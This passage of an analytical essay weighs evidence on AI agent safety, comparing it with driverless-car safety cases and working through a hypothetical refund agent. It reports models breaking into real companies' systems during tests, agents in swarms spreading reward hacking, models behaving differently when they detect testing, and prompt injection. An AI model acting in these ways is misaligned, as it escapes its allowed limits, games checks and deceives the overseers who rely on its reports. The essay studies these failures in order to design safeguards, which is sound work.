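Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) drew attention to OpenAI's brief report on a breach of its own infrastructure on July 19, during a set of tests called ExploitGym.

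These incidents are weak evidence that an agent sorting somebody's email will start breaking into companies, because the testers had asked the models to carry out attacks. They are much better evidence about two safeguards that would matter in any job. The first is the barrier around the agent, which human error removed. The second is the agent's tendency to stop when the facts no longer fit what it was told. In Anthropic's cases both failed together, even though the second was supposed to matter most when the first was gone.

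We can't calculate a rate from these four cases without knowing how many tests gave a model the same opportunity and it stopped. But the cases refute any claim that these models can be relied on to stop. As with a car company's reports, an outsider can accept the admission of the break-ins in full, but can rely on the finding of no concealment only as far as they trust Anthropic's investigation.

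Experts who assumed that a simulated setting made dangerous tests safe should have sharply revised that view after these incidents. The obvious remedy is to make connections to real systems physically impossible. A later incident in a properly isolated test would be far more alarming than any of these.

### Cheating that spreads

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where a fault in one can affect the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) tested this for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The 17 experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

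Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These figures undermine the common safeguard of having a second agent check the first. If each of two agents independently cheated 2% of the time, both would cheat on 0.04% of tasks. If the second cheats 44% of the time when the first has cheated, both cheat on 0.88% of tasks, or 22 times as often. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with paired programs, but it is worse with agents because one can pass its fault to the other, whereas the programs might only have had a fault in common.

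The numbers also allow a rough estimate of when cheating would take over a network. If cheating had a 44% chance of spreading to each honest agent that saw it, one cheat would lead to more than one new cheat, on average, whenever three or more honest agents saw it. Cheating would then spread until no honest agents were left. Vaid's 44% is not quite this probability, since some agents may have had several cheating neighbors. A company could lower the risk by limiting how much of each other's work the agents can see, but they would then cooperate less well.

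The experimental tasks probably offered more chances to cheat than ordinary work does, so the absolute rates of cheating may not hold there. The difference between exposed and unexposed agents is harder to dismiss. Good results from testing agents one at a time provide little evidence for the expansion claim if the agents are then deployed by the hundred.

### What cars have that agents lack

Crash rates are calculated per mile driven, but AI agents have no equivalent unit. Anthropic counts turns, sessions and tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message). It can't reliably tell which of the calls made by customers' agents belong to the same session, and it notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent.

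Whether harm is measured per task or per tool call can change the result. A hypothetical agent makes 50 tool calls per task and does something harmful once in 200 tasks, or once in 10,000 calls. A new version splits the same work into 100 smaller calls and still does something harmful once in 200 tasks. Its rate per call has halved, so its maker could truthfully advertise a lower rate even though users are no safer.

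Agents also lack a human benchmark for most tasks. Police forces record car crashes, but nobody counts how often office workers delete the wrong file or email the wrong customer. Creating such a benchmark from scratch is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars. Even if none of those 100 attempts caused damage, the human rate of damage could still be as high as 3%.

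No law requires the kind of incident reporting for AI agents that NHTSA requires for driverless cars, where even trivial contact can count. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes developers report certain critical safety incidents, but its definition centers on catastrophic risk, death and injury, so it ordinarily wouldn't cover an agent wiping a small company's records. The public mostly learns of incidents that developers choose to disclose or that someone else notices.

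Outside inspectors can have the same problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which judged how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check its reasoning the way IIHS could check Waymo's crash reports, so they have to take its judgment partly on trust.

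Driverless cars have permits for narrow operating domains, but an agent with a browser and a payment account can take on almost any kind of task, and its record may come from only one kind. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public service, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. A good record in software engineering is only weak evidence of how well agents would perform in medicine or finance.

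Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or message so that the agent reading it will follow them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists robustness to such attacks separately from robustness to broken tools, unfamiliar settings and differently worded instructions. The test suite AgentDojo measures how well an agent works normally, how well it works under attack, and how often the attacker gets what they want. Average failure rates are a poor guide to the risk from attackers. If one input in a million makes an agent send money to a stranger, ordinary users may never come across it, but an attacker who finds it can quickly send it to every copy of the agent.

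Koopman's worry about crediting new software with an old version's record applies even more strongly to agents. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, and in May 2026 its list still had no figures for the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a good test result can overstate how safely they will act in real use.

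Agents are in one respect easier to make safe than cars, because many of their mistakes can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample, such as emailing a customer, were irreversible. If a person had to approve only those actions, there would be one request for every 125 tool calls, few enough that people might read them. However, Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. The rule's reliability would depend on how well the software recognizes irreversible actions.

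### What would change people's minds about agents

People who accept this evidence still disagree about what it means. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop about AI doing AI research. Some observers see companies' heavy use of AI as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of earlier software tools. More data on how much code AI writes would do little to settle this disagreement, since both sides expect the amount to rise.

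Naam, who doubts the forecasts, asks for data from real work and wants every leading company, starting with Anthropic, to publish what OpenAI has published. That request is specific enough for a company to meet. If Anthropic's internal figures showed agents succeeding 80% of the time on day-long tasks, they would seriously weaken Naam's argument. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move toward more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models did poorly on them, and said that fully understanding them would take much more work. Kapoor did not say what result would be good enough.

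Willison worries mainly about prompt injection, so the relevant evidence is how often attacks succeed. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to measure this across several models. The firm's independence from the product makes the results more credible, but Anthropic paid for the test, and a fixed set of attacks can't include those a determined attacker would invent next year.

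Among those who favor giving agents more autonomy, Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving every step. It also calls for new ways of monitoring agents after release. Decoy requests could test whether experienced users notice dangerous actions, and evidence that they don't would count heavily against Anthropic's position. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) goes further and holds that the decision to proceed with automated research must depend on the ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices, but it gives no measurement that would show this condition was unmet.

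The clearest recorded changes of mind are about how soon agents will gain new capabilities, and none of them settles whether to deploy agents now. Cotra revised her forecast after Opus 4.6 completed long software tasks in February. She wrote that she no longer thought it likely that agents would still be struggling half the time with 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026. In November, METR estimated that the best public model could complete 27-hour tasks about half the time, which means it still failed at nearly half of 24-hour tasks. Her revision may have gone a little too far, but this is hard to judge because METR had switched to new, harder tasks.

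Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. All the forecasters now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Good forecasters should respond quickly to surprising news, as they did, but much of the evidence for METR's estimate was redacted, and METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace was plausible. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a one-time jump followed by a more moderate acceleration also fitted the published points quite well.

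None of these people has publicly committed to a number for agents, as Koopman did for cars when he wrote of 300 million miles. The financial services proposal comes closest to a procedure for doing so, because it would have testers set the minimum acceptable results before the first run. If a developer published those minimums, it could not quietly lower them after a bad result, and critics who had agreed to them would find it awkward to ask for more after a good one.

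## Combining the evidence in a safety case, with an AI agent as the example

Testers who set minimum results in advance still have to explain why an agent that meets them would be safe. A safety case puts that explanation in writing so that other people can challenge it.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump that is "adequately safe for routine use". The safety case must define which pump this means, what counts as routine use, and how far the developer must reduce each risk. It then divides the claim into sub-claims, here one for each hazard, such as too much insulin, too little, or an infection. It keeps dividing them until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly.

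The step from evidence to claim needs its own justification. A laboratory might show that the pump gave the right dose 10,000 times, but this is little evidence that it will do so for patients if the laboratory kept the pump still and patients carry it around. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for a British defense laboratory, call this kind of justification a side claim. Zipper and Piper's dispute over Waymo was largely about side claims, since they had the same crash counts and disagreed about what they showed.

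A reason to doubt a claim is called a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support it. Videos of Waymos passing school buses rebut the claim that the cars always stop for them. Koopman's point about counting miles driven by old software is an undercutting defeater, because the current software could still be excellent. The safety case's author has to answer each defeater by finding better evidence, changing the system or making a narrower claim.

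### Safety cases for driverless cars

The main American standard is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories developed with Koopman and first published in April 2020. A third edition in March 2023 added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). UL 4600 lists what a safety case has to cover but sets no acceptable level of risk, so two companies can conform to it while meaning very different things by "safe".

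Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that an independent assessor must check the safety case, but the assessor may be an employee of the developer, and the company doesn't have to publish anything. He encourages companies to hire an outside assessor. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, he said that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

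Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the safety case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes two sub-claims for each of the company's criteria. For example, one criterion is that the software must avoid collisions at least as well as a model of an attentive driver. Waymo has to argue that this criterion is reasonable and that its tests give credible evidence that the software meets it.

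*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, ranging from cybersecurity to cars that get stuck in traffic. Waymo sets a target for each before it evaluates a release. The paper doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether they are strict or whether a release only just met them.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee that the company issues no software update without this review (Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*). If that rule already applied in August 2025, the review missed the school bus fault. One miss in years of updates doesn't discredit the review, but it is better evidence of how well the review works than any description of it.

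Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case program and its remote assistance. The auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed staff and checked that the company followed its own procedures. They concluded that the program met an industry consortium's guidance and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases. Waymo doesn't say that the auditors repeated its tests or judged whether the cars were safe enough. If 90% of companies with a sound safety case would pass such an audit, and 60% of companies with a flawed one would too, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The auditors could have provided much stronger evidence by publishing the sub-claims they found weakest.

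Regulators are adopting safety cases anyway. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. Manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as safely as a competent human. They must also keep monitoring it after deployment and run an audited safety management system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Peña asked Congress to require safety cases across the United States, as California already does.

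### Authors who look for support

Industries adopted safety cases after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. But in 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case was lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because an author who has to show that a system is safe will tend to collect favorable evidence and explain away the rest. The bias is worse when the author starts after the engineers have finished, because by then people are reluctant to hear about a flaw in the design. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult to write,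 and may be impossible.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who reviewed Leveson's paper, called this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, since drilling for oil at sea is dangerous whatever documents the regulator asks for. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) dismiss some criticisms of safety cases, including the idea that companies write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry.

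Hawkins recommends stopping after each layer of the argument to look for challenges to it before writing the next. Hawkins also separates evidence that a hazard is under control from evidence that the staff and tools were good, because mixing the two can hide a weak argument behind a large amount of documentation. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want authors to record every defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) and how they resolved it, so that reviewers can judge the answers.

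Waymo added two columns to its safety case tables, one for limitations and one for counter-arguments. The counter-arguments column records only the alternative approaches that Waymo considered and why it rejected them, so an engineer could fill it in properly without asking how the claim might be false. People who don't run the tests write the safety case, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them are internal to Waymo.

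None of these remedies helps much if the person looking for flaws would rather not find any. A company could pay outsiders for each defeater they find that forces a change to the system or the claim, and publish how many they found. If a complicated system has no such defeaters on record, it probably hasn't been seriously challenged.

### Safety cases for AI models

Proposals to use safety cases for advanced AI became common in 2024. That March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. A developer could argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, that the model can be trusted despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers say it is safe. In November, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Safety Institute, published a template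 for arguing that a model lacks the skills for serious cyberattacks. Developers of leading models can no longer make that argument, because their models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

Later work has therefore relied more on controls. In January 2025 Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, from the same institute and the research group Redwood Research, published *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. It concerns a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company. Testers make the agent try to leak sensitive data and measure how often the safeguards stop it, so the argument doesn't depend on the agent being well-behaved.

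Developers have since applied such arguments to models in use. Google DeepMind already required safety case reviews before releasing models with certain dangerous abilities, and in September 2025 it extended them to large internal deployments of some models. In October, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models would sabotage the company's work or its customers' work. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but not with all of the reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic published another such report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

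These documents are about catastrophes, so they would be little help to a shop that wants to know how often an agent will pay the wrong customer.

### An agent that issues refunds

A hypothetical online shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day. An agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, and pays or refuses. The shop's top claim is that, for orders of up to $200 from the past 90 days, the agent takes at most one harmful action per 10,000 requests and causes at most one catastrophe per 10 million.

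A harmful action means paying the wrong person or the wrong amount, revealing another customer's details, or refusing a refund that the shop owes. Wrongful refusals count because otherwise an agent that refused every request would have a perfect record. A catastrophe means losing a million dollars or leaking the whole customer database.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
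| Ordinary errors are rare | A checked sample of real requests | The checkers miss errors |
| A catastrophe is almost impossible | Limits that the agent can't change | The agent can issue gift cards, which the limits don't cover |
| No group of customers is worse off than with human staff | A trial that compares the agent with staff | The trial had too few customers from one group |
| A new model is no worse than the last | Repeated tests and a slow release | The tests lack the kind of request that the new model gets wrong |
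| The shop would notice harm and stop it | Planted errors and drills | The alarm relies on the agent's own reports |

### Thirty thousand checked requests

The shop needs 30,000 requests without a harmful action to show, by the zero-failure rule and with 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful actions is below one in 10,000. Someone who works for neither the agent's vendor nor the refund department has to compare the message, the order and the payment for each request in a random sample. The shop can't rely on complaints instead, because few customers report being refunded too much. At three minutes each, 30,000 checks take 1,500 hours.

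The checkers will miss some errors. If they catch only 80% of harmful actions, the shop needs 37,500 clean checks instead of 30,000. The shop can measure the catch rate by adding requests it deliberately handled wrongly.

A good agent can easily fail this test. One that does harm once in 20,000 requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. After one failure the shop would need 47,400 requests in total, and after two, 63,000. Extending the sample after each failure weakens the test, because an agent right at the limit would pass at one of those three totals about 9% of the time, instead of 5%.

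The shop should choose its sample size before it starts. If it commits to 47,400 checks and allows one harmful action, an agent ten times better than the target has a 92% chance of passing, compared with 74% under the stricter test.

### One catastrophe in 10 million

To show by the same method that catastrophes happen less than once in 10 million requests, the shop would need 30 million requests without one. That would take 82 years, so instead the shop has to limit what the agent can do.

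- Spending caps: the payment program rejects any refund above $200, and stops at $60,000 a day. Genuine refunds come to about $40,000. An agent that went completely wrong would need 17 days to lose a million dollars.
- Reversible actions: refunds go only to the card that paid for the order, and the money leaves after 48 hours. Staff who check the totals every morning can cancel a bad day's refunds.
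- Narrow permissions: the agent can open only the order that a request concerns. It can't export the database, change a customer's card or raise its own caps. These limits matter most for personal data, because nobody can take back a leak.

Ordinary software outside the agent has to enforce all of this. If the shop only instructs the agent to stay under $200, a customer may persuade it to go over. Engineers can read and test a short payment program much more thoroughly than a neural network, which is also why Zhao and colleagues wanted a simple backup system in cars.

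The shop can then split the untestable number into two that it can test:

P(catastrophe) = P(agent attempts one) × P(limits fail, given an attempt)

If checkers count blocked attempts as harmful actions, a clean sample of 30,000 puts the first probability below one in 10,000. Testers can stage 3,000 attempts against the limits, and if every one fails, the second probability is below one in 1,000. Multiplied together, these give one in 10 million. (With 95% confidence in each number, the shop can have only about 90% confidence in both.)

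This gets around Butler and Finelli's result only if the staged attempts resemble those a real failure would produce. Three thousand demands for a $5,000 refund provide no evidence about gift cards. An attacker who finds a gap will use it every time, so the second probability becomes one. Staged attempts can help find gaps, but the shop should base its argument mainly on the engineers' inspection of the payment program.

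### New models and shared faults

Suppose the vendor replaces the model every two months, or about every 60,000 requests. If the shop checks every request, it needs 30 days to reach 30,000, which is half the time the model is in use. If it can check only 200 requests a day, it will have checked 12,000 by the time the model is replaced. Even if it found no harmful actions in those checks, it could not rule out a rate of 2.5 per 10,000.

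Evidence about earlier models can shorten the testing. Suppose the shop is 90% confident before release that the new model does harm at most once in 100,000 requests. Under the conservative Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues, about 8,300 clean checks raise the shop's confidence in meeting the target to 95%. At 200 checks a day, this takes six weeks. If the shop starts at 70%, it needs about 23,300 checks, and the vendor will have replaced the model before the shop finishes them.

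Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound, with some allowance for doubtful data. The shop will struggle to defend 90% on that basis, because it has never checked enough requests to measure a rate as low as one in 100,000. The limits on spending and access are easier to defend, because the payment program stays the same when the model changes.

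Shared faults cause a different problem. Every copy of the agent runs the same model, so if the model misreads the terms of a promotion, it will mishandle every request about that promotion. Suppose the 30,000 clean requests came from 300 promotions, with 100 requests each. The shop has then done only 300 independent tests for this kind of fault. Up to 1% of promotions could still trigger such a fault, so the harm rate could be 100 times the target. When the fault appears, it will produce 100 wrong refunds in quick succession.

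The shop can check a few requests from each of many promotions, and test the agent on each new promotion before customers see it. Its tests should also vary details that seem irrelevant. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a car that uses a pedestrian's shirt color to predict whether that person will step into the road, because of accidental patterns in its training data. A human tester would never think to vary the shirts. A refund agent could just as easily have learned an accidental pattern in the way customers sign their messages.

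### Which evidence should count most

I would rank the evidence by how hard it would be for the shop or its vendor to get a good result if the sub-claim were false.

| Evidence, strongest first | Sub-claim it mainly supports | Result that should halt expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcome data | Ordinary errors are rare | A second harmful action in the planned 47,400 checks |
| Preregistered trials | No group is worse off than with human staff | More harm to a group named in advance than staff caused |
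| Staged release with stopping rules | A new model is no worse | Two harmful actions with the same cause in one stage |
| Incident disclosure | The shop would notice harm and stop it | A fault returns after a fix, or outsiders find a serious incident that the shop missed |
| Capability scores | The agent lacks the skill to get around its limits | A new model is much better at hacking |

Independent outcome data come first because they cover the usual mix of real customers, and the person counting has nothing to gain. They also give the vendor the least room to choose convenient cases. IIHS's count of Waymo's crashes covered far fewer miles than Waymo's own, but it did more to counter the suspicion that the company had chosen what to count.

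In a preregistered trial, the shop publishes what it will measure and how, then randomly assigns requests to the agent or to human staff. The trial would also provide the human benchmark that AI agents mostly lack. If staff make 20 harmful errors per 10,000 requests and the agent makes one, a trial with 10,000 requests on each side would show the difference clearly. The shop should still check the results for particular groups of people, as Koopman and Widen (2024) recommend for cars in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. An agent could make fewer errors overall but wrongly refuse more customers who write in poor English. Trials rank below outcome data because they are short and the staff know they are being watched.

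Staged release limits harm more than it proves safety. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo releases software to part of its fleet first, caps the mileage, and can suspend the service if the cars do worse than predicted. If the shop gives a new model 10% of requests for a month, the model will handle 3,000. A fault that affects one request in 500 would almost certainly appear in that time, after harming about six customers instead of the 120 it would harm over the model's life. But a month without failures rules out only faults more common than one in 1,000, which is ten times the target rate.

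A stopping rule needs a numerical threshold. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the safety case. "We monitor error rates closely" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't specify an error rate at which anyone would have to stop.

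Disclosed incidents can refute a safety claim, but they can't establish how often incidents occur. An organization that reports no incidents may be safe, or it may not be looking for them. Planted errors help distinguish these cases. If the organization finds 19 out of 20 of them, there is some reason to trust its report of no incidents.

Capability scores come last because both safe and unsafe agents can score high. Low scores can be more useful. A model that can't find flaws in software is unlikely to break through the payment program, so a large rise in hacking ability should halt expansion until engineers have retested the limits, even though the vendor will probably advertise the rise as an improvement.

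### The case against ranking

Favarò and colleagues, safety researchers at Waymo, don't rank their twelve criteria. They say that none dominates the others, because each covers a different part of the risk. This is a serious objection to ranking the evidence for the refund agent. The 30,000 checked requests are at the top of the list but provide almost no information about an event that happens once in 10 million. The most important evidence about that event is the inspection of the payment program, which isn't on the list. A manager who has learned to put outcome data first might relax the caps after a good year, removing the main protection against a catastrophe.

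The objection is right that each sub-claim has to pass separately, like Koopman's thresholds for cars. The ranking is still useful when two kinds of evidence conflict over the same sub-claim. If independent checkers find nine harmful actions in 30,000 requests, and the vendor points to a benchmark score of 99%, the shop should believe the checkers. Without an agreed order, people who want to expand can nearly always find some result that favors it. (Favarò and colleagues do say that a single event has blocked a Waymo release before.)

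The stronger kinds of evidence also tend to arrive later. The shop has capability scores before the agent handles its first request, but it gets good outcome data only after tens of thousands of requests. It therefore has to deploy the agent on weak evidence, which is reasonable only if the caps, delays and permissions are already in place to limit the harm from early mistakes.
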